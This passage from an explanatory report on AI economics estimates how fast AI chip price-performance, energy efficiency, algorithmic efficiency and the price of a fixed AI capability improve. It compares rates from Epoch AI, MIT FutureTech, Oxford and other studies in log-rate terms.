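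A 13-fold gain equals more than eight years of progress at 0.30 a year. A developer who moved from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to 8-bit tensor cores over the seven years from 2016 to 2023 gained about 0.37 a year on top of the underlying rate. Developers can make this gain only once, so it would be a mistake to extrapolate the combined rate, at which the cost-effectiveness of AI hardware doubles every year. Numbers can't get shorter than one bit, and developers often train models at higher precision to keep them accurate.

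Epoch AI's latest estimate mostly avoids this problem because it scores a chip by its operations per second times the number of bits in each operand. An H100 gets the same score for 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second as for 1,980 trillion 8-bit ones, so the 0.40 leaves out what a developer gains by using shorter numbers. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic over five years would add about 0.14 a year for those five years and nothing afterwards. The comparison with the P100 still includes some of the one-off gain, since the P100 had no tensor cores.

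### Memory

All these rates use the peak speed on a chip's specification sheet. Actual speed also depends on how quickly the chip can fetch data from memory, and memory has improved more slowly. In Epoch AI's 2023 data, both the memory on an AI chip and the speed of access to it doubled about every four years, a log rate of 0.17. Over ten years, computation growing at 0.30 would increase about 20-fold and memory less than 6-fold. Chips would then spend more of their time waiting for data, and their useful performance would grow more slowly than their peak speed.

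More recent evidence shows that operations per second can understate progress as well as overstate it. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports an index that also counts memory and communication between chips. By this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing capacity became about 1.8 times as useful for running agents. A single year isn't enough to establish a trend.

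Memory prices have recently risen. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, describes price spikes for DRAM and for NAND, the flash memory used for storage. These spikes don't by themselves mean that the long-run decline in DRAM prices has ended. With the log rate of 0.45 and volatility of 0.38 in the Santa Fe data, DRAM should become more expensive in about one year in eight. Under the same model, the chance of the price doubling in a single year is less than 1 in 500.

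### Buying and renting

Many AI companies rent chips by the hour, and rents can rise while the hardware improves. Rents fell at first. *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025) reports that one index of H100 rents went from $3.06 an hour in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025. A forecaster could easily have mistaken this log rate of decline, 0.35 a year, for the hardware trend.

In a separate series from SemiAnalysis, the price of one-year H100 contracts then rose from a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Prices for newer chips rose faster. Tunguz (2026), in *GPU Spot Prices Surge 114% in Six Weeks*, reported that the B200, another Blackwell chip, went from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 in late April. For anyone renting at those prices, the increase reversed almost two years of progress at a rate of 0.40 a year.

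The longest of these rental series also shows increases. Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, follows posted prices at 75 providers and groups chips by release date:

| Chips released | Median price per hour, October 2024 | Median price per hour, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 or later | $2.12 | $5.45 |
| 2020 to 2023 | $1.35 | $1.60 |
| Earlier | $1.77 | $1.06 |

The first row exaggerates the increase because the mix of chips changed. Blackwell chips had hardly begun shipping in October 2024, so that month's median must mostly reflect other products. The middle row is a fairer test. The price of these chips rose at about 0.08 a year before adjusting for inflation, at a time when better alternatives should have pushed it down.

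Rents depend on supply and demand, and supply responds slowly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the time needed to build a one-gigawatt data centre at about two years, and in the meantime the owners of existing chips can charge more. At $1.70 an hour, the rent on an H100 covers its $26,000 purchase price in 21 months, and at $2.35 in 15 months, ignoring the server, electricity and other costs. The rent changed while the chip stayed the same, so purchase prices are a better guide to long-run progress in hardware, though rents matter more to someone budgeting for next year.

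### Computation per watt

The energy efficiency of leading AI chips improves by about 40% a year, a log rate of 0.34, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Epoch AI's 2023 estimate, at a fixed 32-bit precision, was slower, with efficiency doubling every three years, a log rate of 0.23. The chips in these estimates aren't a random sample, because Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware* lists over 180 chips, mostly ones that developers used to train notable models or that manufacturers clearly designed for AI.

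The newest generations seem to be improving at a similar or slightly slower pace. gu-log's *NVIDIA's Compute Magic* (2026), a blog post relaying an analyst firm's figures, reports that 8-bit operations per watt rise 47% from Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, to Blackwell, and 83% from Blackwell to Rubin, the next generation. If each generation takes about two years, the log rates are 0.19 and 0.30 per year. These figures are second-hand, so they carry less weight than Epoch AI's.

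Nvidia's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* claims a far larger gain, with Blackwell delivering up to 50 times Hopper's output per megawatt when running the language model DeepSeek-R1. That best-case figure combines better chips with 4-bit arithmetic, faster memory and faster links between chips. It may be achievable for that model, but much of the gain comes from changes that Nvidia can't repeat every two years.

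### Electricity

Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computation. An H100 draws about 0.7 kilowatts, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the GPUs' share of an AI data centre's power at about 40%. Each H100 therefore needs about 1.75 kilowatts, including its share of cooling, networking and other equipment. At an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs 14 cents an hour, or 6% of the $2.35 rent. Doubling the price of electricity would add another 14 cents, much less than the 65-cent rise in H100 contract prices over five months.

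The price of electricity has no strong trend to extrapolate, because the costs of coal, nuclear and solar power have changed so differently. A long-run log rate of about zero for the price per kilowatt-hour is a reasonable assumption, but it is a judgement based on those cost histories, not a measurement of what data centres pay.

If the price of electricity stays flat and chips do 40% more computation per kilowatt-hour each year, the electricity for a given computation gets cheaper at a continuous rate of 0.34 a year, nearly as fast as the chips themselves.

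### Buildings, transformers, cooling and chip factories

The same reasoning applies to the rest of a data centre, whose costs depend mainly on how much power it handles. The closest long records suggest that these costs fall slowly or not at all. Koh and Magee's rate for transmission lines, per dollar, is about 0.04 a year. Electric motors, which like transformers are mostly copper and steel, improved at 0.03, and the non-turbine costs of wind farms haven't fallen. None of these records directly measures the cost of data-centre construction or cooling, so a rate of 0 to 0.04 for the cost per megawatt is only a rough guess.

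In the short run, costs are rising. SemiAnalysis reports that prices have spiked for gas turbines, fibre-optic cable and rented data-centre space, among other things. Those prices may come down again, as the price of gas power plants did in the 1990s.

Budgets give a rough idea of what data centres cost, but not of how that cost is changing. Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, has a budget of $500 billion, and Epoch AI projects that it will exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029. If the two figures cover the same sites, the budget comes to at most about $55 million per megawatt, including the chips.

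Chip factories are the clearest case of an input getting more expensive. Nagy and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of a factory doubled every three years. But chipmakers spread that cost over a growing number of transistors, and transistors still got cheaper. The price of a chip already includes the cost of the factory, so counting factories separately would count that cost twice.

### How much of the growth is scale

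Better chips account for only part of the growth in AI supercomputer performance. From 2019 to early 2025, the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year, while their hardware cost grew 1.9-fold and their power needs 2.0-fold. Performance per dollar therefore grew about 1.3-fold a year. Measured in logs, higher spending accounted for about 70% of the performance growth (0.64 of 0.92 a year).

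Hardware cost and power grew at nearly the same pace, so the hardware cost per megawatt barely changed, falling at about 0.05 a year, while the computation done per megawatt increased. Colossus, the most powerful of these machines in March 2025, had an estimated $7 billion of hardware and needed about 300 megawatts, or roughly $23 million per megawatt.

### What happens when only the chips get cheaper?

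Costs that don't fall make up a growing share of the total and slow its decline, as with wind power. Nordhaus reports that an ordinary PC in late 2005, an $809 Dell, contained a $218 Intel processor. Suppose the processor's price kept falling at 0.3 a year and the other $591 never changed. The PC's price would initially fall at 0.08 a year. After ten years, the processor would cost $11, the PC would cost $602, and the PC's price would be falling at only 0.005 a year.

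AI data centres probably spend a larger share on chips. The next table uses an illustrative share of 60%, not a measured one, and compares two cases. In both, the chips needed for a given amount of computation get cheaper at 0.3 a year.

| Years from now | Total cost if the other 40% doesn't fall | Log rate at that point | Total cost if the other 40% falls at 0.25 a year | Log rate at that point |
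|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.18 | 100 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 73 | 0.14 | 57 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 53 | 0.08 | 25 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 43 | 0.02 | 6 | 0.27 |

In the first case, buildings, power equipment and electricity cost a fixed amount per unit of computation. The total cost falls at an average rate of 0.08 over the decade and has almost stopped falling by the end. In the second case, their price per megawatt stays flat, but chips do more computation per watt each year. The 0.25 is towards the low end of the estimates for energy efficiency.

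The second case seems closer to how data centres work, because a building that supplies 100 megawatts can house better chips when the old ones wear out. The history of PCs supports it too. A PC's enclosure costs about the same whether the processor inside is slow or fast, so the enclosure's cost per computation falls as processors improve. Nordhaus considered a scenario in which parts that don't compute grew from none of a computer's cost in 1965 to 75% in 2005. Leaving out their cost would raise the rate of improvement only from 0.45 to 0.48 a year.

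Some costs probably lie between the two cases. Networking and memory costs may grow with the amount of computation, and construction costs could rise faster than inflation. If the cost per megawatt rose at 0.05 a year, the other 40% would get cheaper at 0.20 a year instead of 0.25, and the total would fall at about 0.25 a year over the decade. A larger risk is that energy efficiency stops improving, because electricity and buildings would then become fixed costs, as in the first case.

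### Log rates for each input

In the table below, a positive rate means the input is getting cheaper or better. The rates for electricity and for buildings and equipment are judgements based on similar technologies.

| Input | What the rate measures | Period | Log rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | Cost of computation | 1945–1980 | 0.37 |
| Computers | Cost of computation | 1980–2006 | 0.64 |
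| AI chips, bought | Performance per dollar, adjusted for number format | 2023–2025 | 0.40 (0.31 to 0.51) |
| AI chips released 2020–2023, rented | Hourly price, before inflation | 2024–2026 | −0.08 |
| Energy efficiency of AI chips | 16-bit operations per watt | Up to 2024 | 0.34 |
| Memory on AI chips | Capacity and access speed per chip | 2010–2023 | 0.17 |
| Electricity | Price per kilowatt-hour | Long run | About 0 |
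| Buildings, transformers and cooling | Cost per megawatt | Long run | 0 to 0.04 |
| Chip factories | Cost of one factory | Up to about 2011 | −0.23 |

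## How fast do AI algorithms become more efficient?

Better training methods let developers reach the same result with fewer calculations, which saves money just as cheaper chips do. In most estimates for language models, the number of calculations needed falls by a factor of two to six each year, a log rate of 0.7 to 1.8. That is well above the rate of about 0.40 for AI chips, and further above the rate for a typical algorithm outside AI. But the estimates depend heavily on what researchers hold fixed, and much of the gain seems to require training larger models too.

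### Fixing the result

To measure algorithmic efficiency, researchers choose a result, such as a test score, and find the least computation that anyone needed to reach it at each date. They fit a straight line to the natural logarithms of those amounts. Suppose the best method needed 1,000 units of computation for a certain score in 2021, 400 in 2022, 150 in 2023 and 50 in 2024. The fitted line falls by 1.00 a year, so the log rate is 1.00. The computation needed falls by a factor of 2.7 each year, or by half about every eight months.

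Most studies measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. Counting operations instead of dollars means that cheaper chips don't affect the measure.

This procedure shows how fast developers catch up with an existing result. A forecaster may instead want to know how much improved methods contribute to the most capable models. That is harder to measure because it depends on how much computation a 2012 method would have needed to match a 2019 model, and nobody used a 2012 method to train a model that good. Researchers estimate this amount with scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's performance to the computation and data used to train it.

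### The estimates from 2013 to 2025

In 2013, Katja Grace surveyed six domains and found that better algorithms had contributed roughly as much to progress as better hardware. Overcoming Bias' *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms?* considers why the two might advance at similar rates. One possibility is that researchers always have plenty of ideas for better algorithms but can't test most of them until computers improve.

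In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown made an influential estimate of how fast image classification algorithms became more efficient. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, they re-implemented 15 open-source models and found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years. That is a halving every 16 months, or a log rate of 0.52 per year.

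Epoch AI objects that this result depends on the target. Early methods can reach an easy target with a little extra computation, so algorithms appear to have improved slowly. An early method might need an enormous amount of computation to reach a hard target, so nearly all the progress appears to come from algorithms. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted a statistical model to image classifiers instead of choosing one target. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* gives their result as 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, a log rate of 0.92 with an 80% interval of 0.56 to 1.78. This is nearly double the rate that the single-target method gave for the same field.

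Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied a similar method to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They measured how well each model predicted the next piece of text in fixed collections, mainly Wikipedia articles. Prediction error falls as a model gets more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and more training text. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and extra text:

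*error = A / (N × e^(pt))^α + B / (D × e^(qt))^β*

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training text, *t* is time in years, and the other letters are estimated constants. Training computation is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so algorithmic progress increases effective computation at a log rate of *p* + *q*. They found that the computation needed for a given error halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), which is a log rate of 0.99 (0.58 to 1.85). The widely quoted figure of three times a year comes from this estimate.

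Ho and colleagues extrapolated this trend to a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but no gain in their data reached 10,000-fold. Their estimate also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimate far too high or too low.

The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. It leaves out post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions or reason through problems. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to include some of those gains. They combined 38 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, into one capability score for 179 models, and related the score to training computation:

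*capability = k × ln(computation) + b*

The slope *k* is how much capability a model gains from more computation, and *b* is the quality of its algorithms. The estimate of *k* comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, assuming that models within a family share the same methods and differ in scale. The average slope was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives a log rate of 1.77, which means algorithms became about six times as efficient each year.

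This estimate is based on 12 Llama models. The Llama 2 family gives an efficiency gain of four times a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. Ho and Denain's team distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. When they tracked the models with the best algorithms at each date, instead of the most capable models, the estimate rose to nine times a year.

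The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. The analysis applies the simple procedure from the worked example to models from 2023 to 2025, with a separate line for each of several levels on an index of ten benchmarks. The median line falls 16-fold a year, and a weighted average of the lines falls about 60-fold.

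Part of the difference from the earlier estimates is real, because later developers can train on a leading model's output and already know that the result is possible. But the method also gives a higher rate when the first model is inefficient. If the first model in the worked example had needed 3,000 units instead of 1,000, the log rate would have been 1.33 instead of 1.00, even with the same later methods.

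One trend line in the full post shows the estimated computation needed to reach a given level falling 30,000-fold a year. It starts with xAI's Grok 3, which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched about a week later with far less estimated computation, but algorithms didn't improve tenfold in that week. A commenter objected that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model were driving the results. Without them, the median was still 16-fold a year and the average fell only to 44-fold. MIRI's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. The critic forecast a roughly 13-fold fall for the following year on the same measure, so the critic and MIRI disagreed less than it first appeared.

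### Are fast rates normal for software?

A log rate of 1 is unusual but not unprecedented for software. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) traced 113 families of algorithms through 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. Each family solves one mathematical problem, such as sorting a list. For problems with a million items, the median family improved by 15% a year, a log rate of 0.14. The median was 6% a year for a thousand items and 28% for a billion.

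Rates varied widely around the median. Just under half the families barely improved, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, a log rate above 2.4. In most of these, the first method was too slow to be practical and a later one made the problem manageable. Improvements also came in rare, large steps, whereas computer chips improved smoothly. A constant yearly rate therefore describes any single family poorly. Language models combine many techniques, so their progress may look smooth only because steps in different techniques happen at different times.

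Optimisation solvers are a closer comparison, because people measured their speed on real problems. These programs find the best plan under a set of constraints, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. In one of several studies described in Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper, Bixby found that better algorithms made solvers for linear programming, the simplest type, over 1,000 times faster between 1988 and 1995. That is a log rate of at least 0.99, the same as for language models. In another, Koch and colleagues compared solvers from around 2001 and 2020 and found algorithmic gains of 9-fold for linear problems and 50-fold for harder problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Over 19 years, those are log rates of 0.12 and 0.21.

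The studies may not be fully comparable, but they suggest that linear programming improved rapidly, then slowed to about an eighth of that pace. Koch and colleagues also found that many more problems had become solvable, which a speed comparison on older problems does not measure. Hardware became about 20 times faster over the same period, a log rate of 0.16, so algorithms and hardware contributed similar amounts.

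Fichte and colleagues tested satisfiability solvers, which check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. Solvers from 2019 running on 1999 hardware solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s running on 2019 hardware, which suggests that better algorithms and better hardware contributed about equally to the solvers' gains over this period.

The patent-based software rates from Magee's group are too uncertain to help with this comparison.

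### Gains that appear only at scale

The benefit of a better algorithm often grows with the size of the problem. Sherry and Thompson found that algorithms for nearest-neighbour search, which finds the closest match in a collection, improved 15-fold for 100 items and roughly four-million-fold for 100 million.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether language models behave similarly. They trained small models, changed one component at a time and measured how much computation each change saved. The individual savings multiply to 21.7-fold, but all the changes together saved only 7.9-fold because some of them overlapped. Even with generous allowances for improvements they hadn't tested, the total came to less than 100-fold, far below the 22,000-fold gain extrapolated in 2024.

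They then trained a range of sizes of both transformers and LSTMs, the leading network design for language before the transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the two curves to the computation of a typical notable model in 2023 gives a 352-fold gain from switching to an early transformer.

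The other scale-dependent gain came from changing how computation is split between model size and training text. A 2020 study had favoured larger models, but a 2022 study found that model size and training text should grow equally. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this change improved efficiency 3.7-fold at 2023 scale. All the other improvements they counted contributed only 2.6-fold together. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a log scale.

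Gundlach and colleagues spread this gain over 2012 to 2023, which gives 2.1 times a year, or a log rate of 0.74. They say it is only 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain estimated in 2024. But they count the 22,000-fold gain from 2012, whereas Ho and colleagues counted it from 2014. If the compute needed halved every eight months over the full 11 years, the gain would be more than 90,000-fold, so the unexplained gap is nearly 30-fold.

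Small developers gained much less. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, about a millionth of the 2023 scale, algorithms became perhaps 20 times more efficient over the whole decade. That is a log rate of about 0.3, slower than Moore's law.

Because efficiency gains can depend on scale, the measured rate also depends on which algorithm is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a mixture-of-experts transformer, a network in which only some parts work on each piece of text. Its efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by 63% a year as training runs get larger. Its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two, so the growth rate is zero. A fast measured rate can therefore come from using an existing algorithm in larger training runs, without any new invention.

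The weakest part of this work is the extrapolation. Ho notes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, while the conclusions extend about five orders of magnitude further. Over that range, a small error in either curve's slope would produce a large error in the result. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain when they varied the difference in slopes by 25%, but they acknowledge that researchers have spent much more effort tuning transformers than LSTMs.

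If the finding holds, algorithmic progress could slow sharply when training runs stop growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers the alternative explanation that researchers may have produced methods that suit large scale because they knew training runs would keep growing. If budgets levelled off, they might look for methods that save computation at a fixed scale and find more of them than the historical record suggests. Nobody can test this on past data, because training budgets have grown throughout the period.

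### Better data

"Algorithmic" progress also includes better training data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* reports an argument by the researcher Beren Millidge that the term is a misleading name for whatever progress computation doesn't explain.

Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes a direct test from September 2026. Patel and Han took a publicly available training recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models with combinations of the two, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, newer data cut the computation needed for a given score 12-fold, and newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold.

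Patel and Han found the two gains mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in scores. But independent effects on scores don't imply that the savings in computation multiply. The separate gains multiply to 44-fold, but the joint gain Patel and Han measured was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The joint log rate is 0.45 a year, less than half the 2024 estimate.

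They expected a lower figure because their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, too little to benefit from many recent techniques. They also think careful text filtering may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from lower-quality material. If so, the balance between data and methods could be quite different at the frontier.

The distinction matters for extrapolation because most of the newer collections are better selections from the same archive of web pages, and developers can only improve their selection so far. They can also generate synthetic text with existing models, but Patel and Han didn't test how well that works.

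Ho gives both explanations some weight. He thinks data better explains progress in the year or so before he wrote his essay, when models improved without much growth in training computation.

### Computation that the estimates leave out

Developers often train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT with about 3% of its training computation. Studies usually count only the computation used to train the small model, so the apparent thirtyfold gain in efficiency depends on a larger training run that someone else has already done. Ho and Denain's team tried to exclude distilled models for this reason. MIRI kept them, which makes sense because its study measures how quickly others can catch up.

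Reasoning models move computation from training to use by generating long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Ho and Berg (2025) estimate that early ones gained about as much as they would have from ten times more pre-training. Counting only training computation can therefore overstate efficiency gains, as in MIRI's comparison of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B, scored higher and used about a tenth of the training computation, which implies a 40-fold improvement in training efficiency a year. But it costs more to run than the older model because it writes much more text for each answer.

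Finally, none of these estimates includes the computation that developers spend on experiments. Many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, as Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said, so developers have to test them at large scale. This fits the old suggestion that better hardware drives progress in algorithms. If that is right, adding the rates for chips and algorithms as if they were independent is reasonable for describing the past but risky for forecasting progress during a chip shortage, when algorithms might also improve more slowly.

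### Which rate to use

| Source | What it holds fixed | Times per year | Log rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy on images | 1.7 | 0.52 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Performance on images | 2.5 | 0.92 (0.56 to 1.78) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Error in predicting text | 2.7 | 0.99 (0.58 to 1.85) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Error in predicting text, at the scale of each year's notable models | 2.1 | 0.74 |
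| Patel and Han | Score on ten easy benchmarks, small models | 1.57 | 0.45 (0.40 to 0.50) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmark score | 6 | 1.8 (0 to 3.9) |
| MIRI | Level on a benchmark index, catch-up | 16 to 60 | 2.8 to 4.1 |

The intervals are defined differently. Erdil and Besiroglu's is an 80% interval, Patel and Han's covers one standard deviation, and the range for Ho and colleagues' 2025 estimate combines results from different model families. Ho's essay also gives a much wider 95% interval for the 2024 estimate, a factor of 1.5 to 64 per year, after an update to the data.

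*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that three sources agree on a halving every six to eight months. They are the 2024 estimate, a guess of about four times a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a figure of about three times a year that Gundlach and colleagues derived from the falling prices of openly available models. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because one is a guess and another concerns the cost of using models, not training them.

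Ho's own best guess is now a tenfold gain per year, a log rate of 2.3, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. This includes gains from post-training, for which there is little public data. His comparison of GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a much better OpenAI model from 2025 that used about as much training computation, suggests a gain of two to five times per year. Private methods add further uncertainty. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that if leading companies keep their innovations secret, progress among other developers could be much slower than at the frontier.

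For the pre-training of large language models, a log rate of 0.7 to 1.1 is reasonable. Including post-training probably raises it to between 1 and 2.3, but there is much less evidence for that range. Rates of 2.8 or more are suitable only for estimating how soon other developers can match an existing result. For a developer whose training budget stays small, the best available figures are 0.3 to 0.45, about the same as for chips.

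## How fast does the price of a given AI capability fall?

The lowest price of reaching a fixed level of AI performance has recently fallen by a factor of about 5 to 13 each year, a log rate of 1.6 to 2.6. The average price of AI models has fallen much more slowly, even after adjusting for improvements in quality.

The price of a fixed capability is the closest AI equivalent of the unit costs in the Santa Fe database. The price of a watt of solar capacity reflects materials, manufacturing and the seller's profit. The price of having a model answer questions at a stated level of accuracy reflects chips, electricity, algorithms and the seller's profit. Chip prices and algorithmic efficiency each reflect only one part of this.

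METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, calls this measure expenditure at a fixed score, meaning the least a user has to spend for a model to reach that score. The measure is undefined if the model can't reach the score at any price, so a price series can't begin until some model has the capability.

### The price of a token

AI companies charge by the token, a chunk of text that is usually a short word or a few letters. Epoch AI chose scores on six benchmarks and tracked which model reached each score at the lowest price per token.

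The best-known example is GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. It scored 64.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. A million tokens from a model at that level cost $20 in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* credits these figures to Stanford's AI Index 2025. They imply that the price fell 21-fold per year on average, a log rate of 3.1.

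That average depends heavily on the first three months, when OpenAI replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-3.5 Turbo and cut the price from $20 to $2. From then until October 2024, the price fell at a log rate of 2.1, or about 8-fold a year.

Epoch AI fitted 21 trend lines like this one and found that prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The median, calculated from its published data, is close to 50-fold, a log rate of about 3.8. The 900-fold line covers only seven months of 2024, when the price fell 63-fold, from $7.50 to $0.12.

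The five price trends that start in 2024 all fall by a factor of about 180 or more per year, while none of the 11 that start before July 2023 falls by more than a factor of 80. Progress may have sped up, or prices may fall fastest just after a model first reaches a new level of capability. Later evidence supports the second explanation. Epoch AI was unsure whether the fastest falls would persist.

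### Why tokens and tasks give different answers

The price per token is a poor guide to the price of a task if models need different numbers of tokens to complete it. Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 1,000 tokens to answer a question, so each answer costs 1 cent. A year later, a reasoning model costs $2 per million tokens but uses 20,000 tokens per answer, mostly for intermediate steps, so each answer costs 4 cents.

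The price per token fell fivefold, a log change of −1.61, but the number of tokens per answer grew 20-fold, a log change of 3.00. The price per answer therefore rose fourfold, a log change of 3.00 − 1.61 = 1.39.

If the reasoning model's answers are no better, buyers can keep using the older model, and the capability costs the same as before. A price-per-token series would still show a fivefold fall.

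The error can also go the other way. Epoch AI found that in April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for a similar score. The cost fell only about threefold, a log rate of about 1.6, so the price per token must have nearly tripled.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), a study from MIT's FutureTech group, priced whole benchmark runs by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price on offer. The prices came from archived web pages from April 2024 to November 2025. The study then estimated how fast the price of a run fell among models with the same score. Its main estimates use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

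| Benchmark | What it tests | Fall in price per year, unbeaten models (90% interval) | Log rate | Fall in price per year, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 5.3-fold (2.4 to 11.5) | 1.7 | 3.8-fold |
| Mock AIME | Competition mathematics | 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9) | 2.5 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 4.7-fold (0.7 to 32) | 1.5 | 1.6-fold |

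The estimate for software is based on only 13 prices, and its interval includes the possibility that prices rose. On GPQA Diamond, the price of reaching a given score fell 31-fold a year in the highest range of scores but only 1.7-fold a year in the lowest.

Over the same period, the cost of running the best model available on each benchmark rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues explain that if the price of computation falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much computation, the best score becomes ten times as expensive. These estimates are uncertain because they rest on only about five to seven record-setting models per benchmark. They also don't track a unit cost, because the best model is a different product each time.

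In September 2026, Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI published a longer task-based series, estimating that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* explains that they used five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, with data from 2023 onward. For each score, they found the cheapest model that could reach it and counted the tokens it used. The price fell by an average of 47% a quarter, a log rate of about 2.5 a year.

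For example, OpenAI's o3 scored 81.25% on GPQA Diamond in early 2025 at about $0.30 a question, and GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score less than 18 months later for $0.0004 a question. That 725-fold fall is much faster than the average. On average, prices fell by 39% to 43% a quarter for games and 50% to 52% for mathematics, which are log rates of about 2.0 to 2.2 and 2.8 to 2.9 a year.

Prices also fall more slowly as a capability ages. Averaged over the five benchmarks, they fell 66% a quarter when a model first reached a new level and 32% a quarter two years later. The annual log rate of decline dropped from 4.3 to 1.5, so extrapolating from a capability's first year would greatly overstate how cheap it becomes. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* notes that the slowdown is pronounced in three of the five benchmarks. Emberson and Roodman suggest that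 the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until competitors catch up, but they didn't test this.

### The average model gets cheaper more slowly

Most users don't switch to the cheapest model every time a new one appears, so *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026, Oxford Internet Institute) estimates how prices changed across the whole market between January 2025 and July 2026.

Tracking each model's own price gives a log rate of only 0.07, because companies rarely reprice existing models. New models are better than the ones they replace but sell at similar prices, and this method misses that improvement. Zhu instead used a hedonic index, a standard quality adjustment that estimates how much more buyers pay for a better product and subtracts that from the change in price.

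Zhu combined scores on 64 benchmarks into one measure of capability. The average model on sale improved by 1.46 standard deviations over the 18 months, and a model one standard deviation better typically cost 0.56 more in log terms, or 75% more. At that rate, the improvement would have raised the average log price by 0.82, or about 0.55 a year. Zhu's estimate is 0.58 a year because it lets the price of capability change over time. The average posted price rose by only 0.07 a year in log terms, so the quality-adjusted price fell by 0.51 a year, with a 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.89.

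Half of the decline came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data, and the index didn't fall from January to July 2026. The record is too short and irregular to support a forecast.

Other market-wide estimates are also low. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that token prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, which correspond to log rates of 0.63 and 0.45 per year. An OECD index that Zhu cites fell about 80% from March 2023 to January 2025, a log rate of 0.88 per year.

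Averaging over the market doesn't fully explain the gap between Zhu's 0.51 and Emberson and Roodman's 2.5. Even when Zhu tracked only the cheapest model above a fixed capability level, the price per token fell at 0.46 or 0.84 a year, depending on the level. A likely explanation for the remaining gap is that much recent progress has come from using fewer tokens per task, as in the FrontierMath example, and an index of token prices doesn't measure that reduction.

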